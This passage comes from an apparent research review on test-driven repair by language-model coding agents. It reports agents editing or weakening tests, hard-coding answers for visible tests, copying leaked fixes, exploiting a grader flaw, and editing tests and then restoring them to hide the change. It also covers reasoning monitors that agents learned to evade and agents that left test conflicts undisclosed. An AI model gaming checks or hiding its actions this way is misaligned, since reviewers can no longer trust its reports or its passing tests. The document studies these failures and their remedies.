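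Hiding the test and the hints from the model helped little. When Claude learned only whether a patch passed or failed, refinement added 14 passing patches, 8 of them wrong. For GPT-4o, it added 16, 11 of them wrong. The models fitted fewer patches to the test, but they also found fewer correct ones. With such small numbers, the differences in error rates could easily be due to chance.

These results do not prove that reading the failures caused the errors. The loop ran only on tasks where the first patch had failed its test. The bugs that remain are harder, so a patch that passes on a later attempt deserves less trust even when the attempts are independent. Separating this effect from that of reading the failures would require a comparison group in which the model wrote fresh patches for the same tasks without seeing test results. Both models are also old. The closest thing to a replication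 with newer models studied agents' own checks and found that these checks catch very few wrong patches.

### When the failing test is a good one

Ahmed and colleagues also ran the loop with the benchmark's reproduction tests. Of the patches that passed these tests, only 13 of Claude's 223 (5.8%) and 22 of GPT-4o's 194 (11.3%) then failed the regression tests. But using the benchmark's reproduction tests raised the number of tasks that Claude resolved by only 14, about 3% of the benchmark.

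*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) gives each failing test to a separate model with a debugger. Each model reports why its test failed, and another model uses the reports to write a new patch for the original code. Given the developers' tests, TDFlow passed 94.3% of SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Lite, where every system used GPT-4.1 and had access to the tests, it passed 88.8%, compared with 61.0% for Agentless and 49.0% for SWE-agent.

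These scores come from the tests that TDFlow used to revise its patches, so they show that it can pass visible tests but are weak evidence about whether its patches overfit. Three engineers inspected all 800 runs and found seven cases of test hacking, which the next section covers. They did not report how many of the other patches were wrong on inputs that the tests do not cover.

A second experiment gives the best evidence for the third premise, provided the tests are valid. When TDFlow had to write its own reproduction tests, it resolved about 68% of SWE-bench Verified. It resolved 93.3% of the tasks where every test it wrote was valid, meaning that the test failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix. On those tasks, patches revised against TDFlow's own tests usually passed the developers' reproduction tests too. Valid tests are probably easier to write for easier bugs,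 which would inflate the 93.3% figure. Nobody can identify the valid tests this way for an open issue, because the developers' fix isn't available.

Even poor tests can help a system fix more bugs. *REAgent* (2026) reports that its system's generated tests were correct only 23% to 46% of the time on average, and that such imperfect tests still substantially improve results. This is compatible with the findings of Ahmed and colleagues, who also saw a net gain in solved tasks, though it was small and came with a higher share of wrong patches.

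### What agents learn from their own checks

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, tested newer agents, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. They gave each agent 200 SWE-bench tasks under five sets of rules, ranging from unlimited test runs to none. In the strictest setting, they told the agent in the prompt not to run tests and left out the software each project needs to run.

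Banning the two commercial agents from running tests lowered their resolution rates by an average of 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Claude Code resolved 63% of one set of tasks under the ban and 64% with no restriction, and the ban cut its token use by more than half. Between 54% and 66% of the commercial agents' attempts involved a single edit, so the agents often made no revisions that a test result could have guided.

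When these agents failed a task, their patch had passed their own checks in 81% to 100% of cases. In terms of the previous section, f is at least 0.81, so a pass can multiply the odds that the patch is correct by at most 1 / 0.81, or about 1.2, and tells a reviewer almost nothing. OpenCode, an open-source agent running the weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, passed its own checks in only 11% of its failures. A stronger agent more often gets its checks to pass before it submits, so reviewers lose the warning that a failed check would have given.

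Running tests may still be useful. The fixes for SWE-bench tasks are public, and a model that has memorized a fix can reproduce it without running tests. Lin and colleagues tried to rule this out with the Qwen model, whose training data predates SWE-bench Verified. It resolved 10% of tasks with or without test runs. But the fixes were on GitHub before SWE-bench Verified existed, so the model may have trained on them. The official tests also reject some correct patches, so some of the recorded failures were not real failures.

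Part of the problem, Xu and Wu found, is that many of these checks do not exercise the bug. They also ran the checks on the developers' fix, and it failed 26.9% of those that the buggy code had failed and the agent's patch had passed. These checks depended on details of the agent's solution, so a team that reused them to judge other patches would reject valid ones.

Xu and Wu then tried telling the agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, when a passing check would also have passed on the original code. In comparison runs, the agent got a general reminder that a passing check may cover only part of the issue.

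| | No message | General reminder | Result on the original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted with no passing check that exercised the bug | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| At least one passing check exercised the bug | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Resolved the task | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

The agent gathered better evidence but did not write detectably better patches. The evidence could still help whoever has to accept or reject the patch. A statistical model using only basic facts about the task and run scored 0.52 at predicting whether an attempt had succeeded, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the check results raised the score to 0.69.

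Asking a model to write more tests is not a substitute for using test results to revise a patch. According to Xu and Wu's summary, *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that six models wrote tests about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, and that prompting for more or fewer tests had no detectable effect on repair.

### Tests that weaken as a model repairs them

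An agent that wrote its own test can respond to a failure by changing the test instead of the code. Sometimes it should. The review *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that an assertion may fail because of a fault in the test, the code, the environment or someone's reading of the requirement. But if the agent's only goal is to make the test pass, the easiest change is to weaken the test.

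Li, Yu and Yuan (2026), in *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap*, give an example from ChatAssert, a tool that writes the final assertion of a Java test and revises it until it passes. The test adds one connection to a pool and should check that the pool contains one connection. ChatAssert's attempts were:

```
assertEquals(1, cm.count("default"));
assertTrue(cm.count("default") > 0);
assertNotNull(cm);
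```

The first attempt correctly expected 1 connection but used the wrong pool name, `"default"`. The second used the same wrong name and required only that some connection exist. The third passed, but it checks only that the connection manager exists, which would be true even if adding a connection did nothing. The correct assertion keeps the expected count of 1 from the first attempt and replaces `"default"` with `poolKey`.

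To measure the effect, Li and colleagues planted small faults in the programs and scored each assertion by how many it caught relative to the developer's assertion. With GPT-5-mini, 73.2% of ChatAssert's assertions passed, compared with 61.4% of those the model wrote from a single prompt without revision. On the 183 tests that every method passed, single-prompt assertions scored 91.7% and ChatAssert's scored 86.3%. An assertion that is always true scored 41.9%, because some faults stop the test before it reaches the assertion. Li and colleagues' own tool, which gives the model more code and some values from the running program but only one attempt, scored 92.8% and had a higher pass rate than ChatAssert.

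That experiment treated the existing program as correct. In bug fixing the program is faulty, and a test revised to match the faulty behavior will fail once the bug is fixed. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) planted a fault in the scientific library SciPy that inverted a check for a missing optimizer. The generated test asserted that an ordinary call should raise an error, so it passed on the faulty code and would fail once the fault was fixed. In most of the pull requests studied, at least one planted fault led to such a test.

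Models that can change a test to make a patch pass do not always do so. In Ahmed and colleagues' refinement loop, Claude could change the code or the test, and in 18 of its 22 successful refinements it changed only the code. A team can check for weakened assertions directly. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026) did this for tests that models had updated after a code change, using GPT-5.4 to compare each repaired test with the developers' version. Without a developers' version, a team could compare the repaired test with the test as it stood before the loop began.

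Feedback can also get credit for gains that came from extra attempts. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two small models write tests for programming problems over three rounds. After each round, they told the model which of its tests had caught which faulty programs. A placebo version gave the same kind of message but scrambled the matches between tests and programs. On 114 problems, the share of faulty programs caught was 0.13 percentage points higher with real feedback than with the placebo for one model, and 0.50 points lower for the other. A follow-up on 138 more problems was inconclusive, so the details of the feedback may still help somewhat. Without the placebo, the second model would have seemed to gain 2.7 points from feedback.

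### Losing a correct patch

Revision can also break a correct patch. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, repeatedly asked two small models to fix C++ programs from programming contests, some of which had no bugs. The models could answer that there was nothing to fix, but they often reported bugs in correct programs. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from a correct program and made one small edit at a time, its edits broke a correct program 29.3% of the time and repaired a broken one 6.2% of the time. Some runs never settled. In one, the model changed a length from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then changed it back in the next round, confidently explaining each change.

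The models saw no test results and no record of earlier edits. The prompt also left out the problem the program was meant to solve, so they had to guess at the intended behaviour. This is an extreme case, but it shows what happens to a revision loop that has nothing to check its edits against.

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, found that repeated revision can break correct functions even when the model receives test results. They made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model revise each of 30 short Python functions three times, whether or not the function was already correct, and repeated this with five random seeds. With up-to-date test reports, 82.0% of the functions were correct after the first revision and 67.3% after the second. The share that had been correct at some point rose from 82.0% to 84.7%, so the second revision fixed some functions while breaking others.

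They give a simple rule for when another revision is worthwhile. Let α be the chance that a revision repairs a wrong program, β the chance that it breaks a correct one, and q the chance that the current program is correct. On average, revising does more harm than good when

q > α / (α + β)

With Gemini's rates above, the threshold is 0.062 / 0.355, or about 0.17, so the model should leave a program alone if it has more than a 17% chance of being correct.

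Gao and colleagues tested what affects α and β by starting many revisions from the same wrong and correct programs and varying the information they gave the model. The table shows the results out of 135 for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

| What the model saw | Wrong programs repaired (7B / 14B) | Correct programs broken (7B / 14B) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail only | 105 / 115 | 0 / 4 |
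| Up-to-date test report | 113 / 120 | 5 / 4 |
| No test result | 97 / 126 | 0 / 10 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 105 / 119 | 2 / 17 |
| Report from an earlier, wrong version | not tested | 12 / 34 |

For the 7B model with an up-to-date report, the threshold is 113 / 118, or about 0.96, so revision is nearly always worthwhile. Outdated reports did the most damage. One function encodes text by shifting each letter four places, and the wrong version shifted it twelve. When given the wrong version's failure report, the 7B model changed the correct 4 back to 12 with all five seeds. Long agent sessions contain many outdated test logs, so this could plausibly happen in practice, although larger models may handle them better. Neutral text also led the 14B model to break 17 programs, so the length of the message explains some of the damage.

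A repair loop can record which version of the code each test result belongs to and keep the last version that passed, so that a bad edit doesn't replace working code. Gao and colleagues tried this, accepting an edit only if it passed a separate set of tests. Their loop then broke none of the 135 correct programs, down from 13, but it also repaired fewer wrong programs, 93 instead of 100. All 13 broken programs came from three functions, so the benefit is uncertain.

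Their results on when to stop are clearer. When the loop stopped on the model's judgment alone, 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. When the loop also required the visible tests to pass, 2.4% were wrong, and the share of runs that ended with a correct program rose from 70.3% to 77.8%. On these short functions, the visible tests still helped catch wrong programs after the model had received the test results.

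### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Gao and colleagues' rule depends on an estimate of q, which can become wrong if the proposer keeps adapting to the check. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) offers a procedure that limits false acceptances however the proposer adapts during a run. The procedure requires a quick check that scores each proposal, and a record of past runs in which a more trusted check has labelled every proposal right or wrong.

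1. At each round, the procedure collects the wrong proposals from the same round of the past runs.
2. For each of them, and for the new proposal, it estimates how much more typical its recent scores are of a right proposal than of a wrong one. Call this estimate L.
3. It calculates the new proposal's share of the total and multiplies it by the number of proposals compared:

   evidence = (m + 1) × L(new) / (L(new) + sum of L for the m past wrong proposals)

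4. It accepts the new proposal if the evidence is above a threshold.

A wrong new proposal doesn't differ systematically from past wrong ones, so its evidence averages at most 1 and is rarely high. In the basic version, a loop that spreads its error limit evenly over the rounds accepts its first proposal when the evidence reaches the number of rounds divided by the limit. For ten rounds and a limit of 10%, that threshold is 100. With m past wrong proposals from that round, the evidence can't exceed m + 1, so the loop needs at least 99 of them to accept anything. With a second batch of labelled runs, the procedure can safely lower the threshold.

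For a loop that returns one patch, the guarantee limits the chance that a run ends by accepting a wrong patch. With a limit of 10%, a loop that works on 100 bugs would accept at most 10 wrong patches on average. More than 10% of the accepted patches can still be wrong. If the loop accepted patches for only 20 of the 100 bugs, half of them could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold.

The past runs must also resemble the new one. A team that switched models or started fixing a different kind of bug would have to label new runs.

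Hegazy and colleagues tested the procedure on protein design rather than patches. Two generators proposed protein structures over 30 rounds, a fast prediction model scored them, and the slower AlphaFold 3 supplied the labels, using 300 labelled runs for each generator. In a separate simulation, the quick check became steadily less reliable during the run, and the false acceptance rate averaged 8.2%, below the limit of 10%.

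Labels would be harder for software teams to get, because they have no equivalent of AlphaFold 3 to evaluate thousands of intermediate patches. They would also need a more informative check than the ones agents write for themselves. If nearly all wrong patches pass those checks, as Lin and colleagues found, right and wrong patches get almost the same scores, and the procedure would have to reject almost every patch to keep its guarantee.

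## Patches that exploit the tests

Revising a patch after a failed test is normal, even though it can lead to overfitting. But a proposer can also pass the check by exploiting a weakness in it instead of fixing the program. The fourth premise is that the proposer doesn't do this.

Researchers often call all such behaviour reward hacking, but it takes four different forms. A search can find a gap in the tests by chance. A proposer can write code that fits only the visible cases, change the tests or the harness, or copy a leaked solution. These forms differ in how much information about the oracle they require and in whether "cheating" is a fair word for them.

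### Exploits by blind search

A proposer can exploit an oracle without knowing anything about it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers whose evolutionary programs surprised them, including three about GenProg. In one, MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

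In the third story, the tests compared each program's output with ideal output stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files when it ran. Because of how the researchers had written the test function, the deletion gave every candidate in the population a perfect score.

GenProg received only a score for each candidate. Random edits produced these programs, and selection kept them. The empty list and the sleeping programs scored well because of gaps in the tests, while the deleted files show that a blind search can even damage the oracle by accident. GenProg was not cheating, because it had no rule to break and produced the high scores the researchers had asked for. They solved the problems by changing the scoring or ruling out certain program behaviours.

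A language model can do the same things with more information, and usually with instructions that say what it may not do.

| Form | What the proposer needs | Can the patch still be correct? | Is it cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumbling on a gap in the tests | A score for each candidate | Only by luck | No |
| Fitting the visible cases | The tests' inputs and expected outputs, or repeated results | Only if no other inputs matter | If the instructions forbid it |
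| Changing the tests or harness | Write access, and some luck or knowledge of where they are | Yes, if the test was wrong | If the instructions forbid it or the proposer hides it |
| Copying a leaked solution | Access to the solution, but no knowledge of the tests | Yes, and it often is | On a benchmark, usually; in daily work, often not |

SPR copies values from a failing test into its conditions. When it writes the 1900-only patch, it belongs in the second row, but nobody would accuse it of cheating. An edit to a test can also be innocent. In a pilot for *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), a small Qwen model was given tests that contradicted each other and was not told to leave them alone. In 9 of 12 runs, it edited the contradictory test, then reported that it was done and described what it had changed.

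### Tasks that no correct patch can pass

It is often hard to tell whether a patch that passes the tests solves the task or exploits the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that a correct solution cannot pass. For the February function, this would mean changing the expected answer for 2024 from 29 to 28, so that a function could pass only by departing from the leap-year rule.

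ImpossibleBench alters the tests of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles. Each task has two versions, one with a single wrong expected value and one with two tests that contradict each other. For the SWE-bench tasks, it excludes any altered test that the developers' fix or the unmodified code could pass. Agents could read and edit the tests, but were told in the prompt not to change them, and to stop and explain if a test conflicted with the specification.

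GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one wrong value and 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks whose tests had one wrong value. The eight models used four methods: editing the tests, writing special cases for the tests' inputs, returning different answers to identical calls, and changing how the program compares values. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods. Models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, so difficulty was probably not the main cause.

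These tasks are artificial, but an agent can face the same choice on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's audit found many tests that reject correct solutions. False rejections therefore do more damage than the precision formula implies, because they can also give a proposer a reason to look for another way to pass.

Two studies from late 2026 tested newer models on similar tasks. Ghosh used the LiveCodeBench half of ImpossibleBench. Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks for *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. Each task had four tests that agreed with the specification and one that contradicted it.

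| Tasks | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, one wrong value (Ghosh) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6% |
| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.3% |
| 20 small Python tasks (Ozer and Nti) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% |
| | Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% |

Newer models don't reliably cheat less. A model's cheating rate can also vary between sets of tasks. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 43% of the tasks in one set and none in the other. Asking a model about its intentions doesn't help much in predicting whether it will cheat. In Ozer and Nti's written dilemmas about taking shortcuts at work, GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut.

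"Cheating" only partly describes what the agents did in Ozer and Nti's experiment. The prompt told them to follow the specification but also said the task would be accepted when all tests passed, and they could not do both. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority, none of seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Much of the original cheating may therefore have been a bad choice between conflicting instructions. The failure to disclose the conflict is harder to excuse, because the three models that cheated recognized it in their reasoning in 95% of cases but clearly disclosed it in only 27%.

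### Code that fits only the visible tests

Impossible tasks show whether an agent will exploit a test when it has no honest way to pass. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, looked at what agents do when an honest pass is possible but takes a lot of work. Their 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. The held-out tests combine those features in ways the specification already requires. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a held-out test joins them, groups the rows and filters the groups. The measure is simple:

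gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests

The models tested were GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax. Nearly all of them passed almost all the visible tests, so their visible scores were similar, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. The average gap between visible and held-out scores for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search strategy used with it. Stronger models generally had smaller gaps, but every model had one. For every tenfold increase in program size, the gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points, although the fit was loose (R² = 0.21).

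In the most blatant case, Codex was given the task of writing a C compiler and produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible test programs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the run kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests, just as selection by score had kept GenProg's empty list.

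Zhao and colleagues count any gap between visible and held-out test scores as reward hacking, which stretches the term. They report that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. That is test overfitting, or perhaps just unfinished work, since combining features is harder than building them one at a time. Adding visible tests for combined features cut the average gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened the gap on the compiler task by 25 points.

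They also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision, with a well-known compiler test suite as its target. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Most of the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, which the developers had never tested because the original test suite contained only valid programs.

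### Leaked solutions

A copied solution is a different problem, because the patch may well be correct. A developer with a bug that someone else has already fixed would want an agent to find that fix. On a benchmark, though, a copied patch is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a bug that nobody has fixed.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used language models to review 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. They counted a violation only when evidence showed what the agent did, that it acted knowingly, and that the action affected, or was meant to affect, the grade. Many violations involved solutions that the benchmark's designers had left in a project's version history. The table shows how common violations of all kinds were among the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the compared models had passed.

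| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Violations rose steeply as models improved, then almost disappeared in the two newest models. Fable 5.1's drop is partly due to tasks it no longer passed. But Fable 5 had a violation on 67% of the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, so the tasks Fable 5.1 failed don't explain most of the drop. The agents did not all have the same network access or view of each project's history, so comparisons between models are less exact.

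The improvement may not extend to other kinds of tasks. *CheatBench* (2026) planted clues to reference answers in tasks such as protein design and creative writing. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash found more of the clues than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and acted on more of those they found.

These results suggest another way agents may have passed the broken SWE-Bench Pro tasks that OpenAI found. An agent that reads the developers' fix can learn details that the tests require but the issue doesn't mention.

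### Cheating that spreads between agents

Coding agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's submissions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna, on tasks from ImpossibleBench. Every agent was told not to change the tests or write special cases for their inputs, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task as specified. The agents that broke these rules were cheating, because the rules were clear and they could have stopped and explained instead.

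When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. Vaid hadn't planted the first cheats in this experiment; 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

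One sentence in the instructions caused most of that 33%. It said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When given this sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Ozer and Nti's prompt contained a similar sentence, which could help explain GPT-5.6 Sol's 86%.

Cheats spread even when they were caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and that the code itself shows them how to pass a test that every honest solution fails. The second explanation would explain why even rejected cheats spread.

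In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share of agents that cheated on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when it could see an accepted cheat.

AI agents have also exploited a grading flaw that researchers had not planted. *DeepMind's cheating math agents* (2026), in the newsletter Import AI, quotes a DeepMind report on 100 agents working together on 71 open mathematics problems. After about an hour, they had correctly solved 37. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

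### Training on test results

An agent that copies a teammate's cheat may not keep the habit, though training can make it permanent. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents worked on two problems in the same conversation, and the record for the second was always empty. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record for the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose record was empty both times. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

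Developers of language models now often train them by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, tests score each attempt, and training makes whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the tests accept a bad patch, training therefore makes the model more likely to write similar patches, including for other bugs. Classical repair tools did not have this problem. If GenProg found a loophole in the tests, the loophole spread through the population of candidate patches for that bug, but GenProg started on the next bug with the same random edits. Prophet did learn from earlier patches, but people had written them.

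*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) catalogues what Qwen-Turbo, one of the team's models, did on its training tasks. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and switched off network access for tasks that did not need it.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
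| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the harness | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Most of these behaviours were associated with a lower pass rate. This doesn't prove that they were useless, because the model may have used them on tasks it was already failing. Retrieving the solution was associated with a much higher pass rate, which training rewards.

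A rough calculation shows how quickly training could make a rare behaviour common. Suppose each round repeats each behaviour in proportion to its pass rate. Attempts that retrieve the solution pass 72.3% of the time and the rest about 59.4%, so each round multiplies the odds of retrieval by about 1.22. Starting from 4.3% of attempts, retrieval would make up half of them after 16 rounds. Real training is more complicated, but a small advantage can compound in the same way.

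The Qwen Team then trained the model with and without a monitor that reviewed each attempt and penalized shortcuts. The table gives average results on three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

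The model trained without the monitor passed more tests but solved far fewer tasks legitimately, so a team that looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the wrong model. The monitor probably contributed to the improvement, but it was used both to train the model and to measure the result, so a model that had learned shortcuts the monitor could not detect would also have scored well. Vaid cites a similar case, in which Baker and colleagues added a monitor of the agents' reasoning to the training reward. Under strong optimization, the agents kept exploiting the tests but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. The Qwen Team tried to keep the monitor current by having an AI reviewer look for new shortcuts during training and adding them to the monitor's list.

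### Remedies and their effects

The most direct remedy is to restrict access to the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on the SWE-bench tasks fell to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Performance on ordinary tasks recovered when agents could read the tests but not change them. Read-only tests worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests, but they could not stop a model from writing special cases.

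Instructions are easier to change, and some had large effects.

| Remedy | Model and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions about faulty tests (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5, contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions about faulty tests (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5, contradictory SWE-bench tasks | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5, contradictory SWE-bench tasks | 54% | 9% |
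| Option to stop and ask for a human (Zhong and colleagues) | o3, contradictory SWE-bench tasks | 49% | 12% |
| "This session is recorded." (Ghosh) | Claude Sonnet 5.5, LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong value | 22 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| A ban on special-casing the tests (Ghosh) | Claude Sonnet 5.5, LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong value | 22 of 60 | 1 of 60 |

Strictly worded instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short puzzles but did much less on realistic repair tasks. On those tasks, an explicit option to stop, which ended the attempt as soon as the agent used it, worked far better. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Vaid's agents also had permission to stop, but most of them still cheated after seeing an accepted cheat.

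Explicitly banning special cases seems more dependable than telling agents they are being monitored. In Ghosh's experiments, a notice that the session was recorded helped, but a plain ban on special cases helped more, and neither measurably reduced honest passes. Ozer and Nti told agents that a human auditor would review every file change, and found no effect that remained significant after statistical corrections.

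For teams of agents, the timing of a warning matters. Vaid had an honest agent post a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not mark the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when it did. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, but did not try this.

Blocking the route an agent used to reach a leaked solution can leave other routes open. In one of Luo and colleagues' three case studies, the first repair stopped the recorded exploit, but the same information was still available by another route. They therefore ran fresh attempts after each repair. After the final repairs, none of the attempts reached the leaked information, and the reviewers judged every passing attempt legitimate.

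A reviewer also needs an accurate account of what the agent did. Ghosh kept a signed log of every command, stored where the agent could not reach it. The log recorded three runs in which Sonnet 5.5 edited a test, ran it, and then restored the original, so the final files showed no sign of the change. In a staged demonstration, a scripted agent rewrote its own transcript and fooled a simple automatic judge, but the signed log still contained the steps missing from the transcript. Sonnet did not alter its transcript in any of the 40 runs that gave it the chance, so the log is so far mostly a precaution against such tampering.

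The log doesn't replace a reviewer. Fixed rules applied to it caught 27 of 55 cheats, while a language model that read the full record caught all 55. Those cheats were simple special cases in short programs, but on the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues' older monitors caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating. One monitor accepted a patch that did the opposite of what the issue asked, because the agent had described the change as backward compatibility.

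The language model in Ghosh's study also caught all 55 cheats from the agents' final reports alone. After each task, Ghosh asked the agent to describe what it had changed and anything the user should know, and every agent that had cheated disclosed its special case. Without being asked, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52 cheats. Asking takes only one message, but how well this works depends on the model. The agents in Ozer and Nti's study also had to submit a report, and most of those that cheated did not clearly disclose the conflict.

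## Adding tests and filtering patches

Restricting access to the tests stops some exploits, but it does not strengthen a weak check. The fifth premise is that people can strengthen the oracle with a manageable amount of effort, either by adding tests or by filtering the patches that already pass. A tool can easily find new inputs, since it can call the February function with any year, but it is hard to know what the program should do with them. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. The methods in this section differ mainly in where they get that information.

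| Method | Source of the expected answer | Works before a human fix exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Generated inputs compared with a reference | The human fix | No |
| Crash and memory checks | The rule that no program should crash or misuse memory | Yes |
| Similarity of execution traces | The assumption that a fix barely changes runs that were already right | Yes |
| Learned classifiers | People's verdicts on earlier patches | Yes |
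| Model-written reproduction tests | A model's reading of the issue | Yes |
| Mutation-based strengthening | The human fix | No |
| New inputs run on the old program | The old program's output | Yes, where the old program was right |

### Comparing a patch with the human fix

DiffTGen looks for inputs on which the patched program and a reference version behave differently. Someone then has to judge whether the difference is an error. Wu and colleagues report that it found such inputs for 39 of 79 suspect patches. The other 40 may be correct, or DiffTGen may have missed inputs that would show they are wrong.

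RGT, short for random testing with ground truth, caught 274 of 381 patches that researchers had labelled wrong. DiffTGen caught 143 of the same 381. RGT also flagged 16 of 257 patches labelled correct. On review, ten of those 16 turned out to be mislabelled and the other six were false alarms, some caused by inputs the program was never meant to accept.

Random inputs often miss rare faults. Testing 100 random years would expose the 1900-only patch about half the time, because it is wrong in roughly three years out of 400. The same test would expose the century-rule patch, which is wrong in one year out of 400, only about 22% of the time.

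Both tools need the human fix, as PatchDiff does, so they work for auditing a benchmark but not for deciding whether to accept a patch for an open bug.

### Crashes and memory errors

Crashes and memory errors are wrong in any program, so Opad runs the patched program on generated inputs and rejects the patch if it introduces either. Wu and colleagues report that Opad rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches. It would accept all three February patches, since none of them crashes. Opad can also reject a correct patch that triggers an older, unrelated fault, and its developers found one such case.

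How well the check works depends on the programming language. In *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2017) adapted it to Java and tried it on 110 wrong patches. It caught none of them with up to 20 generated tests per patch, and three with up to 50. Java already prevents most memory errors, so few patches can cause one.

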